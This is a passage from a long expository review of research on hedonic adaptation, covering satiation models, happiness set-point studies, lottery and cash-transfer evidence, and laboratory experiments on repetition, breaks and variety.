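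None of these simulations involved listeners. As Leqi and colleagues note, real recommenders usually learn from purchases, ratings or clicks, and a program that maximizes clicks would learn when people want a song again.

### The order of an evening

A planner can vary portion sizes as well as schedule rest. In Baucells and Sarin's satiation model, the best plan for consuming a fixed budget of a satiating good is U-shaped, with larger portions in the first and last periods. This is because no satiation carries over into the first period, and satiation from the last portion can't reduce any later pleasure.

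Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, study a similar problem for businesses that sell experiences. In their model, customers get used to the level of what they have just had and gradually forget it. Li, Dai and Qi describe the resulting schedule as U-shaped too, with the best activity first or last. They then show that a peak in the middle can be optimal when customers forget some activities faster than others. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* also allows for a good mood carrying over into the next activity, which favours putting the best one at the beginning or in the middle.

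A dull stretch in such a programme may be deliberate, but it needn't be unpleasant. Das Gupta's *The Design of Experiential Service Processes* also maximizes the total pleasure that customers remember, whereas the cumulative optimizer maximizes the total they experience. The evening customers remember most fondly may not be the one they enjoyed most at the time.

### Pleasure that needs a lack

Skipping a day has so far meant only missing that day's pleasure, but some pleasures seem to require discomfort first. The economist Tibor Scitovsky argued in *The Joyless Economy* (1976) that comfort and pleasure compete. Comfort is the absence of discomfort, while much pleasure comes from relieving discomfort, so someone who is never cold or hungry misses the pleasure of getting warm or fed.

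In Baucells and Sarin's combined model, going without can push satiation below zero, into craving. A unit of consumption that would give a pleasure of 1 to someone neither sated nor craving gives 2.25 to someone with a craving of one unit. Their example is a warm shower after a long hike in the cold.

They also work out how to get the highest possible peak in a single period from 100 units. Consuming everything in the last period gives a peak of 10. The highest peak, 12, comes from consuming 26 units, waiting through four empty periods, and then consuming the other 74. A planner maximizing total pleasure would reject this plan, because under their equations it totals 6.4, against 10 for consuming everything in the last period. The first portion adds 5.1, but craving during the four empty periods subtracts 10.7.

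The psychologist Richard Solomon gave a stronger reason to expect that suffering could increase total pleasure. His 1980 paper on opponent processes, subtitled "The Costs of Pleasure and the Benefits of Pain", applies the theory to experiences that are unpleasant at first, such as parachute jumps and saunas. A novice jumper is terrified and then relieved. With repetition, the fear shrinks while the elation afterwards grows and lasts longer, just as withdrawal grows with repeated use of a drug. If that is right, an experienced jumper may gain more pleasure after landing than the fear took away. But experienced jumpers chose to continue, and people who felt only terror presumably stopped, so the jumpers' experience is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone were frightened.

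Relief can even make pain pleasant. In *The importance of context* (2013), Siri Leknes and colleagues report that volunteers rated moderately painful heat as unpleasant when the alternative was harmless warmth, but as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. The relief came from comparing the moderate pain with the worse pain they might have received. That threat was credible only if the intense pain sometimes arrived, so ratings of the moderate pain alone can't show whether the volunteers were better off over the whole session.

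According to Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, people judge an experience partly by its place in the range between the worst and best they have in mind, and partly by its rank among the others. The average rank is about a half under any schedule, so a planner can improve only the range part, by placing most experiences near the top of that range. Under this theory, the best life therefore has frequent highs and rare lows.

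A planner who trusted these judgements would arrange an occasional disaster. Suppose someone's days are worth between 5 and 10, spread evenly, and both parts of the judgement count equally. The average judgement is then 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one day worth 0 in every hundred raises it to 0.62, because an ordinary day now sits three-quarters of the way up the range. This rise could reflect a change in how people use the scale rather than in what they feel. The low point also has to stay real to people. Baucells and Sarin remark that reminding a child of starving children elsewhere doesn't make dinner taste better, and they cite Parducci for a contrast that does work, warm cider after a ball game in the cold.

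### Would a maximizer inflict deprivation?

Deprivation raises the total only if the extra pleasure afterwards exceeds the suffering and the missed pleasure combined. In the table, when each session subtracts 0.1 from the total, the double portion has an advantage of 0.088 per two-day cycle. If hunger on the day off subtracts more than 0.088, that advantage is gone.

Baucells and Sarin's combined equations can test this more precisely. Suppose a person's standard is fixed at one unit of food a day, and half of any surplus or craving carries over to the next day. Eating one unit every day then feels neutral, with a pleasure of zero. If the planner withholds food for a day, the person's pleasure that day is −2.25. Two units the next day bring a pleasure of 2.30, with 1.59 from relief and 0.71 from the surplus, so the two days together yield 0.05 more than eating one unit on each.

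Almost all of that 2.30 only offsets the earlier suffering. The relief makes up for 71% of the suffering, and under these equations it can never make up for more than 100%, however deep the craving. The small net gain comes from the saved food, which gives extra pleasure once the craving has gone. If less than 45% of the craving carries over, abstinence followed by relief lowers total pleasure.

The planner also can't increase total pleasure by alternating fast and feast days. Some of each feast's effect would carry over into the next fast, and the person would feel the loss of that as well. The fast lowers pleasure by 2.41 and the feast raises it by 2.12, so the person loses 0.30 every two days compared with eating normally. With a fixed standard, alternating is worse than eating normally at any rate of carry-over below 100%, as long as losses weigh more than gains.

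Causing suffering for the sake of relief would increase total pleasure if the relief outweighed the suffering. Suppose relief were always 1.2 times as large as the suffering it ended. Then a suffering of 1 would produce a net gain of 0.2 and a suffering of 10 a net gain of 2, so the planner would have a reason to make things as bad as possible first. Solomon's parachutists may be an example after many jumps, and a planner that took Parducci's judgements at face value would act as if such cases were common. But people get hungry, cold and tired anyway, so the planner can often provide the pleasure of relief by choosing when to meet those needs, for example by timing meals, without creating new ones.

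### The leaky jars

Plato raised a more basic objection in the *Gorgias* in the fourth century BC. Socrates describes two men who store wine, honey and milk in jars. One man's jars are sound, so he can rest once he has filled them, but the other's leak, and he must keep pouring day and night or suffer terribly. Socrates thinks the first man is better off. His opponent Callicles replies that the man with full jars lives like a stone, because pleasure comes from filling the jars and he has none left.

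The satiation model supports Callicles. The hundredth daily portion gives a pleasure of 0.05 if nothing ever drains, 0.41 if half drains each day, and 1 if everything does. A planner maximizing total pleasure would therefore choose the leakiest jar, provided there was enough wine to keep refilling it.

Socrates' man suffers when he stops pouring, but the satiation model assigns no pain to an empty jar. In the habit model an empty jar hurts, so a larger leak is no longer clearly an advantage. Socrates also asks whether a man who itches and can scratch all his life lives happily, and Callicles is reluctant to say yes. A planner maximizing total pleasure must count that life as happy if the scratching feels good enough. Even after subtracting the discomfort of all the itching, it could still rank that life above the life of the man with full jars, whose contentment counts only if he feels it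 as pleasure.

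## Panel surveys and lottery studies of the happiness set point

If the hedonic treadmill theory is right, winning a fortune or becoming paralysed should make little lasting difference to happiness. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) tested this in *Lottery winners and accident victims* by interviewing 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 controls from the same areas (found through the phone book), and 29 people paralysed in accidents.

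Everyone rated their present happiness on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. All three groups also rated how much they enjoyed ordinary things, such as eating breakfast, hearing a joke or talking with a friend. The winners averaged 3.33, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 3.48.

The ratings of ordinary pleasures are more relevant to escalation. Brickman and colleagues had expected a big win to make small pleasures less enjoyable by contrast, and the winners did enjoy them significantly less than the controls did. Contrast should also make ordinary pleasures such as breakfast more enjoyable after a catastrophe, but the accident victims rated them no higher than the controls did. Brickman and colleagues suggested that the victims were comparing the present with an idealized past. That may be right, but if a disaster can either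 raise or lower the standard of comparison, the theory is hard to test.

The study's numbers don't support the claim that made it famous, that people adapt to almost anything. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) recalculated the gap in happiness between the accident victims and the controls as about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), which most psychologists would consider large. The victims' average was above the middle of the scale, so they weren't miserable, but that isn't evidence of adaptation because nobody knows how happy they were before their accidents.

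The lottery comparison was too small to settle much. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) converted its result into the units of their own, much larger study. They estimated that the average prize, worth $1.18 million in 2011 money, was associated with a rise in happiness of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.7. So winning may have had no effect or raised happiness by nearly as much as paralysis lowered it.

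### Following the same people

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so when someone marries, loses a job or falls ill, researchers can compare that person's answers from before and after the event. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has asked its members about life satisfaction every year since 1984.

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people. On average, satisfaction rose around the time of a wedding and then returned to its earlier level, within a few years according to Luhmann and Intelisano. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. People who lost their jobs also reported lasting drops in satisfaction, and Diener and colleagues say nobody has a good explanation for why the drop persists after people find new work.

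Disability had the largest and most lasting effect. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after its onset and found very little recovery. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction.

Other studies mostly agree that life events affect happiness, but not always on how long the effects last. Anusic, Yap and Lucas (2014), in *Testing Set-Point Theory in a Swiss National Sample*, found marked changes in life satisfaction around major events such as marriage, widowhood and disability. In Germany, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, found little evidence that men adapt to unemployment, though people did adapt to divorce. Diener and colleagues, however, list divorce among the events with lasting effects.

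The choice of baseline may explain some of this disagreement. Someone whose marriage has been failing for three years probably rates their happiness low well before the divorce. If researchers use the last rating before the divorce as the baseline, the person seems to recover completely, but an earlier baseline would show a lasting loss.

Conclusions about adaptation also depend on the comparison group. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, who matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, as in other studies. But the single people became less satisfied over the same years, so the married people were probably more satisfied than they would have been if they had stayed single. Apparently complete adaptation to marriage could therefore be a lasting benefit offset by a general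 decline in satisfaction.

*Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* also used matched controls, and its results look more favourable to the set point. It reports that life satisfaction, self-esteem and three other measures stayed fairly stable over a year across three categories of stressful event, but such broad categories can hide a lasting drop after one particular event. *Navigating life's twists and turns* finds weaker links between events and well-being the longer ago the events happened, but it compares different people at a single point in time, so it shares the main weakness of the 1978 study.

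The largest synthesis, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), combined longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings. Most panel studies measure only these judgements, which are rather distant from momentary liking.

### How much of the set point survives

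Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to the treadmill theory. The first corrected the claim that people return to neutral, since most people return to a level above it. In a World Values Survey, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. A baseline above neutral weakens the case for escalation, as does a pleasure that never fades completely.

The second revision is that set points differ between people, partly because of inherited temperament. The third is that one person can have several set points, because the components of well-being don't all change together. In an Australian panel, positive and negative feelings both declined with age while satisfaction with work and home rose. Negative feelings were also more stable than positive ones. Over eight years, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was 0.48 for negative feelings and 0.23 for positive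 ones. A fixed personal baseline therefore seems to describe negative feelings better than positive ones.

Fourth, the set point can change. Fujita and Diener compared each German participant's average life satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. Satisfaction had changed significantly for 24% of participants, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%.

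The last revision is that people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. On average, people returned to their baseline after getting married, but those who reacted most strongly tended to remain above it many years later, while others became less satisfied and stayed that way. People who were less satisfied beforehand also tended to gain more from marriage, possibly because the most satisfied already had plenty of support from friends and family.

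In 1989 the Australian researcher Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed that personality pulls both people's happiness and the events in their lives back to a personal equilibrium. By 2008 Headey was calling for a paradigm shift, because a theory built to explain stability couldn't explain why a substantial minority's happiness changed permanently. He later argued that people's choices affect their happiness, including their choice of partner, how they balance work and leisure, and how much they exercise and take part in social life. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that satisfaction changes. Panel surveys can show that people who exercise more become more satisfied, but greater satisfaction might also lead people to exercise more.

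Robert Cummins argues that mood has a set point. He proposes that mood normally stays within a narrow range, roughly 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale in his illustration, and that the body and mind defend this range. A severe challenge can overwhelm this defence, but mood returns to the range once the defence recovers. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that Headey's evidence concerns life satisfaction and Cummins's theory concerns mood, so they could both be right. Cummins's theory would be hard to disprove, though, if any long-lasting change in mood could be explained as a defence that hadn't recovered yet.

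A partial set point fits the data better than a fixed set point or none at all. In a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack, stable influences accounted for 52% of the differences between people in life satisfaction and 42% of those in affect, compared with 83% for personality. Circumstances, passing moods and measurement error account for the rest of the variation in well-being, which is about half.

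### Money that arrives by chance

Panel surveys can't fully separate the effect of an event from the kind of person it happens to. Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets the money. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. In one lottery, they compared each large winner with non-winners of the same age and sex who had held the same number of tickets. In the others, scratch-card winners went on a television show where a second draw set the size of the prize, so the researchers could compare winners of large and small prizes. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, and the team published its analysis plan before receiving any answers.

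Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and satisfaction with personal finances by 0.067 standard deviations. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were too small to distinguish from zero.

The gain in life satisfaction didn't fade over the period covered. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000. The effect on financial satisfaction, however, shrank with time. These comparisons are less secure than the main result, because chance decided how much people won but not when they won.

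The result counts against complete adaptation, but winners tended to spend the money slowly and still had some of it more than a decade later, which is different from still enjoying a purchase made long ago. The survey also missed the first five years after the draw, when happiness could have soared and then mostly faded. Earlier studies with shorter follow-ups were too imprecise to show whether this happened.

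The Swedish study's estimate for happiness itself was close to the 1978 study's, which converts to 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000. Brickman and colleagues may therefore have been right that winners end up only slightly happier. But neither study measured happiness rising and then falling, so adaptation is only one possible explanation. The money may never have made winners much happier.

Cash-transfer trials can measure well-being soon after people receive money. Lindqvist and colleagues cite trials in which unconditional grants improved well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, but not in Ecuador. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported in 2022 on a trial in which two wealthy donors funded gifts of $10,000 each to 200 people in several countries. The recipients became happier than the controls, and the gains were three times as large in lower-income countries as in higher-income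 ones.

The benefits faded more in a longer American trial, which paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a control group $50 a month. Sarah Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients had less stress at first, but that the benefits were short-lived. By the second year, although the payments continued, the researchers could rule out even small improvements in mental health. People may have got used to the money, or they may have taken on new commitments that brought new worries.

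### Could the baseline be raised?

If people do return to a personal level of happiness, raising that level might do more good than supplying better stimuli. But in 1996 the behavioural geneticists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from twin data that genes account for about 80% of the stable component of well-being, and suggested that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller".

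The 80% applies only to the stable part of the differences in life satisfaction. If that part makes up 52% of the differences, genes account for about 42% of the differences at any one time, close to the 30% to 40% that Luhmann and Intelisano give as the average across studies. Heritability also depends on the environment. When everyone grows up in similar conditions, genes explain more of the remaining differences, even if their effects are the same. The comparison with height doesn't support the pessimism, since average height rose a great deal in many countries during the twentieth century as diets and health improved.

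Diener and colleagues cite psychological exercises whose benefits lasted at least six months and a programme whose benefits lasted a year or more. These results are encouraging, but a year is too short to show that a baseline has moved, because people who lost a spouse took about eight years to get most of the way back to theirs.

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish suffering and raise everyone's normal level of well-being. Some experiences would still feel better than others, but even the worst would feel good. He distinguishes this from the uniform bliss people might seek from a brain electrode, because people who felt equally good about everything would have no reason to choose one thing over another.

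Pearce's proposal would affect escalation less than it seems to. Frederick and Loewenstein's formula for pleasure has two parts, a constant for things that always feel good and a response to the gap between an experience and what the person is used to. Pearce would in effect raise each person's constant. In the subtraction model, someone who wants a steady pleasure of 10 has to raise the dose by 2 every step. If their constant rises by 5, they need half as much pleasure from the stimulus, so the dose rises by only 1 per step. If it rises by 10, they don't need to escalate at all. But someone who wants to feel 10 points better than usual still has to add 2 each step, and a myopic optimizer with no upper limit still takes the largest dose available.

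Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from Scotland, is the best-known example of what a different baseline might be like. At 66 she had a hand operation and needed almost no pain relief. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she had two genetic changes affecting the enzyme FAAH. One was a deletion in FAAH-OUT, a then little-understood stretch of DNA next to the FAAH gene. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a molecule the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her anandamide levels were high, and she had the lowest possible scores on anxiety and depression questionnaires.

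She had apparently been like this all her life, which suggests that a lasting biological change needn't wear off the way a drug's effect does. But she is one person, and nobody can know how cheerful she would have been without the mutations. The questionnaires also didn't measure how much pleasure she felt, only how little she suffered. There were drawbacks too, as she was forgetful and sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled it.

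Drugs that block FAAH haven't reproduced her condition. One raised anandamide in people with knee arthritis but didn't relieve their pain. In a 2016 French trial of another, one volunteer died and others suffered neurological damage, probably because the drug affected something other than FAAH. Most differences in temperament don't come from one powerful mutation. A 2016 study of nearly 300,000 people found three genetic variants linked to well-being, each explaining only about 0.01% of the differences between people.

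Cameron's burns also raise the question of whether a reduction in pleasure could protect people as well as pain does. Pearce thinks that a drop from very good to merely good could carry the same information. The surgeon Paul Brand and his colleagues tried something similar when they built sensors to warn people who had lost feeling in their hands through leprosy. Patients ignored the warning lights and sounds. When the team switched to painful electric shocks, patients turned the system off whenever it interfered with what they wanted to do. This doesn't refute Pearce, because the patients had lost a sense and were not living at a higher baseline, but it does suggest that people can understand a warning and carry on anyway.

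### What a yearly question misses

A wedding or a lottery win usually happens once, and the surveys then ask about life in general. They don't record how often people repeat a particular pleasure or how much they enjoy it each time. A person could tire of a favourite song, move on to louder music and then give up music altogether without changing their yearly answer. Another could answer eight every year while tripling their spending on a hobby, and the surveys wouldn't show whether the extra spending kept them at eight or made no difference.

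Regular payments come closest to a repeated dose. Some of the Swedish winners received monthly instalments for 10 to 50 years, and Lindqvist and colleagues found clear benefits only among people who had won lump sums. People may get used to a steady payment, or each additional dollar may have mattered less because the monthly prizes were larger on average. The result could also be due to chance, since the team found differences in two of 20 such comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. No one raised the payments as people got used to them, so the study can't show whether a larger payment would have pleased people again, or for how long.

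## Laboratory experiments on repetition, breaks and novelty

Experiments can measure how enjoyment of a food changes over a single meal, which yearly surveys can't. In *Sensory specific satiety in man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) had 32 people taste eight foods and rate how pleasant each one was. Everyone then ate one of the foods for lunch and rated all eight again 2 and 20 minutes after finishing. Ratings fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others. Edmund Rolls later found that this effect, called sensory-specific satiety, occurs even when people chew a food without swallowing it, so it doesn't require a full stomach.

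In a second experiment, with 24 people, the same pattern affected how much they then ate. Variety therefore tends to raise intake. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* describes a lunch of four successive plates of sandwiches, at which people ate a third more when the fillings differed than when they were the same. People also ate more yoghurt when given three flavours in turn than when given only one, even if that one was their favourite. If the amount people eat reflects how much they enjoy it, serving the best item every time gives less enjoyment than mixing in items they like less.

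The difference between items can be trivial. *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior* (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982) reported that after people ate chocolates of one colour, the taste of that colour lost more of its pleasantness than the taste of the other colours, even though the chocolates differed only in appearance.

Adaptation can also carry over from one day to the next. Leonard Epstein and colleagues served macaroni and cheese five times to 32 women, half of them obese, who could eat as much as they liked. According to FoodNavigator's *Does menu diversity lead to over-eating?* (2011), women who got the dish on five consecutive days ended up eating about 100 calories a day less, while those who got it once a week ended up eating about 30 more. A day between servings was too short to prevent the decline, but a week was long enough. However, Epstein's team measured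 how much the women ate, and a woman might eat less of a dish she still enjoys because she knows she will get it again the next day.

*Differential effects of daily snack food intake on the reinforcing value* (2009) measured women's liking for a snack separately from their motivation to get it. For two weeks, 31 obese and 27 non-obese women ate 0, 100 or 300 calories of the same snack every day. Among those who ate 300 calories a day, both obese and non-obese women came to like the snack less. The non-obese women also became less willing to work for it, but the obese women worked harder.

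That is the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking, without any drug. The groups were small, though, with about ten women for each combination of weight and portion. *Effects of daily snack food intake on food reinforcement*, a follow-up with 53 participants, reports that the effect also depends on how calorific the snack is. *Sensitization of food reinforcement is related to weight status* (2012), which draws on three studies from the same laboratory, finds the increase in motivation in only a subset of obese people. Most non-obese people became satiated.

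### Interrupting a pleasure

Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis reported in 2008 that people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, if a 20-second break interrupted it. Quoidbach and Dunn (2013) describe the experiment in *Give It Up*. Breaks also make unpleasant things worse. According to the Maclean's article *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, people found the noise of a vacuum cleaner more annoying after a pause.

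Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) then tested the idea on television, which most people would rather watch without adverts, in the six experiments of *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*. The scores in the first two rows of the table compare the programme with another one. The rest are ratings of the programme itself.

| What people watched | Viewers | No break | With breaks | Scale |
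|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom | 87 | −0.90 | 0.92 | −5 to 5 |
| Cartoon sword fight | 102 | 4.47 | 5.38 | 1 to 7 |
| Film about ducks | 140 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 1 to 9 |
| Two nature films | about 130 | 4.62 | 5.20 | 1 to 9 |
| Sword fight, viewers up to 35 | 107 (both ages) | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1 to 9 |
| Sword fight, viewers 36 and over | | 6.4 | 5.7 | 1 to 9 |
| Calmer dance video | 98 (both videos) | 3.41 | 5.35 | 1 to 9 |
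| Fast-paced dance video | | 5.38 | 5.15 | 1 to 9 |

The sitcom might have seemed more enjoyable only because the adverts were so much worse. To test this, the researchers interrupted the sword fight with an advert that people liked about as much as the cartoon. In the duck experiment, everyone saw the same two adverts, either during the film or before and after it. Viewers who saw the film straight through enjoyed the second half less than the first (3.53 against 4.06). With interruptions, the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

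The nature film experiment matters most for escalation because it used no adverts. Some viewers watched a three-minute film about bison and another about deserts, one after the other. Others watched the first half of each film and then the second half of each. Both groups saw the same six minutes of film, but those who alternated enjoyed it more.

Nelson and colleagues explain this by noting that a habituated response can return after a rest, which is called spontaneous recovery, or after something new, which is called dishabituation. An advert or a switch to another film can work in both ways, because it lets time pass and is also new. Alternating between two pleasures provides a rest from each, which a stronger dose of the same pleasure can't do.

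In 2012 Remco Havermans suggested that sensory-specific satiety doesn't involve dishabituation, which would mean that eating something else doesn't revive the pleasure of the first food. Only time away from the food would then help, so switching quickly between two dishes would restore less pleasure than switching between two films.

The evidence for rotation over stronger doses is also indirect, because none of the six experiments compared a break with a louder, faster or more exciting version of the same programme. They show that a modest change can restore some of the lost pleasure, but a stronger stimulus might have restored more, at least for a few minutes.

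The older viewers preferred the sword fight without a break, although the difference between the age groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Breaks also didn't increase enjoyment of the fast-paced dance video, which the researchers had picked because enjoyment of it hardly fell over six minutes in a pretest. People may tire of livelier material more slowly, as research on habituation to strong stimuli suggests, but comparing two videos that differ in many ways can't establish that. The results for the ducks and the two nature films were only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.041, against a threshold of 0.05), and results that close to the threshold often fail to replicate.

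People don't expect breaks to increase their enjoyment. Students who only read a description of the sitcom experiment predicted that adverts would spoil the show. Nelson and colleagues add that even someone who knew about the benefit might refuse the break, because at any given moment the sitcom is more fun than an advert for a law firm. An optimizer that considered only immediate pleasure would refuse it for the same reason.

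### A week without chocolate

Quoidbach and Dunn tested a much longer break. They had 55 students eat a piece of chocolate in the laboratory and come back a week later for another. In between, 16 gave up chocolate, 18 took home about two pounds of it with instructions to eat as much as they comfortably could, and 21 received no instructions.

After the second tasting, the students rated their mood on a scale from 1 to 5. The abstainers averaged 3.07, those given two pounds of chocolate 2.56, and the controls 2.64. The abstainers also savoured the chocolate more, scoring 5.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.03 and 4.31 for the other two groups.

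Neither score measures liking very directly. The mood questionnaire covered feelings such as enthusiasm and didn't mention chocolate. The savouring score averaged four things: how closely students attended to the taste, whether they looked forward to eating the chocolate again, whether they planned to tell a friend about it, and how much enjoyment an observer saw as they ate. Only the observer's rating comes close to measuring a hedonic reaction.

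Giving up chocolate seems to have preserved the pleasure of the first tasting without adding to it. The abstainers' mood was 0.15 points higher than a week earlier, which could easily be chance, while mood in the other two groups fell by 0.38 and 0.35 points. Part of that fall may have had little to do with chocolate, since a second visit to a laboratory is less interesting than the first.

The heavy eaters ate chocolate on about six days of the week, compared with just over three for the controls, yet the two groups' moods after the second tasting were almost identical. If more frequent doses deepen adaptation, the heavy eaters should have enjoyed the chocolate less. The result doesn't support that idea, though a comparison between groups of about 20 can easily miss a moderate difference.

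Seven of the 23 students who had to give up chocolate did not return, compared with two of the other 41. Quoidbach and Dunn found no earlier differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but students who found a week without chocolate miserable may well have been more likely to drop out. The experiment also didn't measure the pleasure that abstainers lost during the week, which anyone trying to maximize total pleasure would need to know before recommending abstinence.

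### Whether people think themselves into boredom

Most of these experiments change what people eat or watch, but some psychologists believe that changing how people think about it can be enough. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, argues that adaptation is at least partly a "thinking problem", a view he attributes partly to his 2025 review with Hong. Klausen and colleagues also hold that judgement and context contribute to adaptation, along with sensation and attention.

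Redden (2008), in *Reducing Satiation*, found that people tired of jelly beans more slowly when the labels named the flavours, such as cherry or orange, than when every bean was labelled just "jelly bean". Both groups ate equally varied beans and enjoyed them about equally at the start. Redden proposes that specific labels draw attention to the differences between the beans, so eating them feels less repetitive.

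The opposite advice can also work. *When promoting similarity slows satiation* reports five studies with music, art and food in which pointing out what the items had in common slowed satiation. The paper's explanation is that people then grouped the items into one category and noticed how much variety it contained. Both explanations could be true, but together they make it hard to predict which label will help.

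In one of O'Brien's experiments, people played the same game repeatedly and tired of it more slowly when their winnings went to a charity of their choice than when they kept the money. In a related experiment, people spent $5 a day for five days on either the same small treat for themselves or the same small gift for others, and the givers' happiness faded more slowly. The game is the better test because only the meaning of the activity differed. But that meaning was part of the reward, so people may adapt more slowly to helping others than to getting money.

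Imagination can produce some of the effects of eating. Larson, Redden and Elder (2014), in *Satiation from sensory simulation*, found that repeatedly evaluating pictures of food reduced people's enjoyment of similar-tasting foods. *Exploring the effects of habituation and scent in first-person 360-degree videos* describes an experiment by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in which people who imagined eating an M&M 30 times then ate fewer real ones than people who imagined it once. Morewedge's team concluded that imagining had reduced people's desire for the food without making it less palatable.

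This finding has also held up better than many in psychology. It was one of 13 that replicated when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake*, which includes a test with gummy bears and 95 students in Vienna, reports that the effect occurs only when people have enough self-control. The evidence for that condition is weaker, because other teams have struggled to replicate the idea that self-control runs out with use.

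Attention doesn't always prolong pleasure. Epstein's group found that people salivated less and less at repeated food cues, but that listening to an audiobook or doing a memory task prevented the decline. More demanding tasks had a bigger effect. Quoidbach and Dunn's savouring score, by contrast, counted close attention to the taste as a sign of savouring. The conflict may arise because Epstein's group measured salivation, not pleasure. What people attend to may also matter, since noticing that a jelly bean tastes of cherry is different from noticing that it is the twentieth one.

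Suzanne Higgs and colleagues reported in 2008 that patients with amnesia still showed sensory-specific satiety, even though they had no memory of having recently eaten. They couldn't have grown bored by dwelling on a meal they didn't remember, so at least this kind of fading seems to work without conscious thought, although thought may speed it up or slow it down in other people.

People also predict their own boredom poorly. O'Brien's team stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a science museum in Chicago. Some predicted how much they would enjoy going round again immediately, and others went round again. The predictions were too low, apparently because visitors remembered what they had seen and couldn't imagine what they had missed. The sitcom forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much they would tire of an uninterrupted show. Both results are plausible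 because a museum has more left to discover than a half-hour sitcom. But if people abandon things they would still enjoy, some of their search for novelty doesn't come from adaptation.

### How different the next thing has to be

Changing how people consume something familiar can renew their enjoyment of it. O'Brien describes an experiment in which some people ate popcorn with chopsticks and others with their fingers. The chopstick users enjoyed the popcorn more in the first round, but by the second round the chopsticks had become ordinary and the advantage had gone. Anyone who relied on this approach would need to keep finding new ways to consume the same thing.

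Rotating among familiar things avoids this problem because it depends on recovery and can reuse the same items. How similar those items can be depends on the time between them. In *What constitutes food variety?*, Epstein, Robinson and colleagues fed people macaroni and cheese until they stopped working for more. They started working again when the food changed to either a different type of macaroni and cheese or chicken nuggets. In *Sensitization and habituation of motivated behavior in overweight and non-overweight children* (2008), chocolate had the same effect on children who had tired of macaroni or pizza.

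Over several days, small changes to a food no longer kept intake up. Epstein, Fletcher and colleagues (2013), in *Food characteristics, long-term habituation and energy intake*, gave 31 overweight children a laboratory meal every day for a week. Some always got the same macaroni and cheese, some got similar versions of it, and some got a variety of rich foods. The researchers compared how much the children ate on the first and fifth days, when all of them had the same macaroni. Intake fell for the children who had eaten the same or similar dishes and rose for those who had eaten a variety. The pattern was much the same when another 30 children ate their dinners at home for four weeks.

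Slight variations might therefore sustain someone's enjoyment for an evening but not for a month. The remedy is to offer things that differ more, and they don't have to be more intense. Chicken nuggets, for example, differ from macaroni without being more extreme. Wilkinson, Hinton and colleagues found that people expect this effect when planning a meal. When shown pictures of two courses, participants chose a larger second course and expected to enjoy it more when it differed more from the first.

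Variety isn't always necessary either. *Is variety the spice of life?* argues that its value depends on how quickly people consume things. A shopper who loves strawberry yoghurt may buy some vanilla for the week as well, then leave it uneaten. If a day between pots is enough for the pleasure to recover, the shopper would have done better to buy only strawberry. A day wasn't enough for the people who ate macaroni in Epstein's experiment, but they were eating whole meals of it.

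These experiments are too short to show whether people eventually tire of variety itself. The nature films lasted six minutes, and the popcorn test had two rounds. Even the dinners at home lasted only four weeks. The children who ate a variety showed no sign of losing interest, but the researchers recorded only how much they ate.

None of the food and television experiments let people choose between something different and something more extreme. The best-known experiment that did was reported by Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant in 1986. For six weeks, volunteers watched an hour a week of either common, nonviolent pornography or innocuous films. Two weeks later, the researchers left each person alone with a selection of videotapes. Those who had seen the pornography showed little interest in more of the same and tended to choose less common material, such as bondage and sadomasochism. The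 shift was strongest in men who weren't students and weakest in female students.

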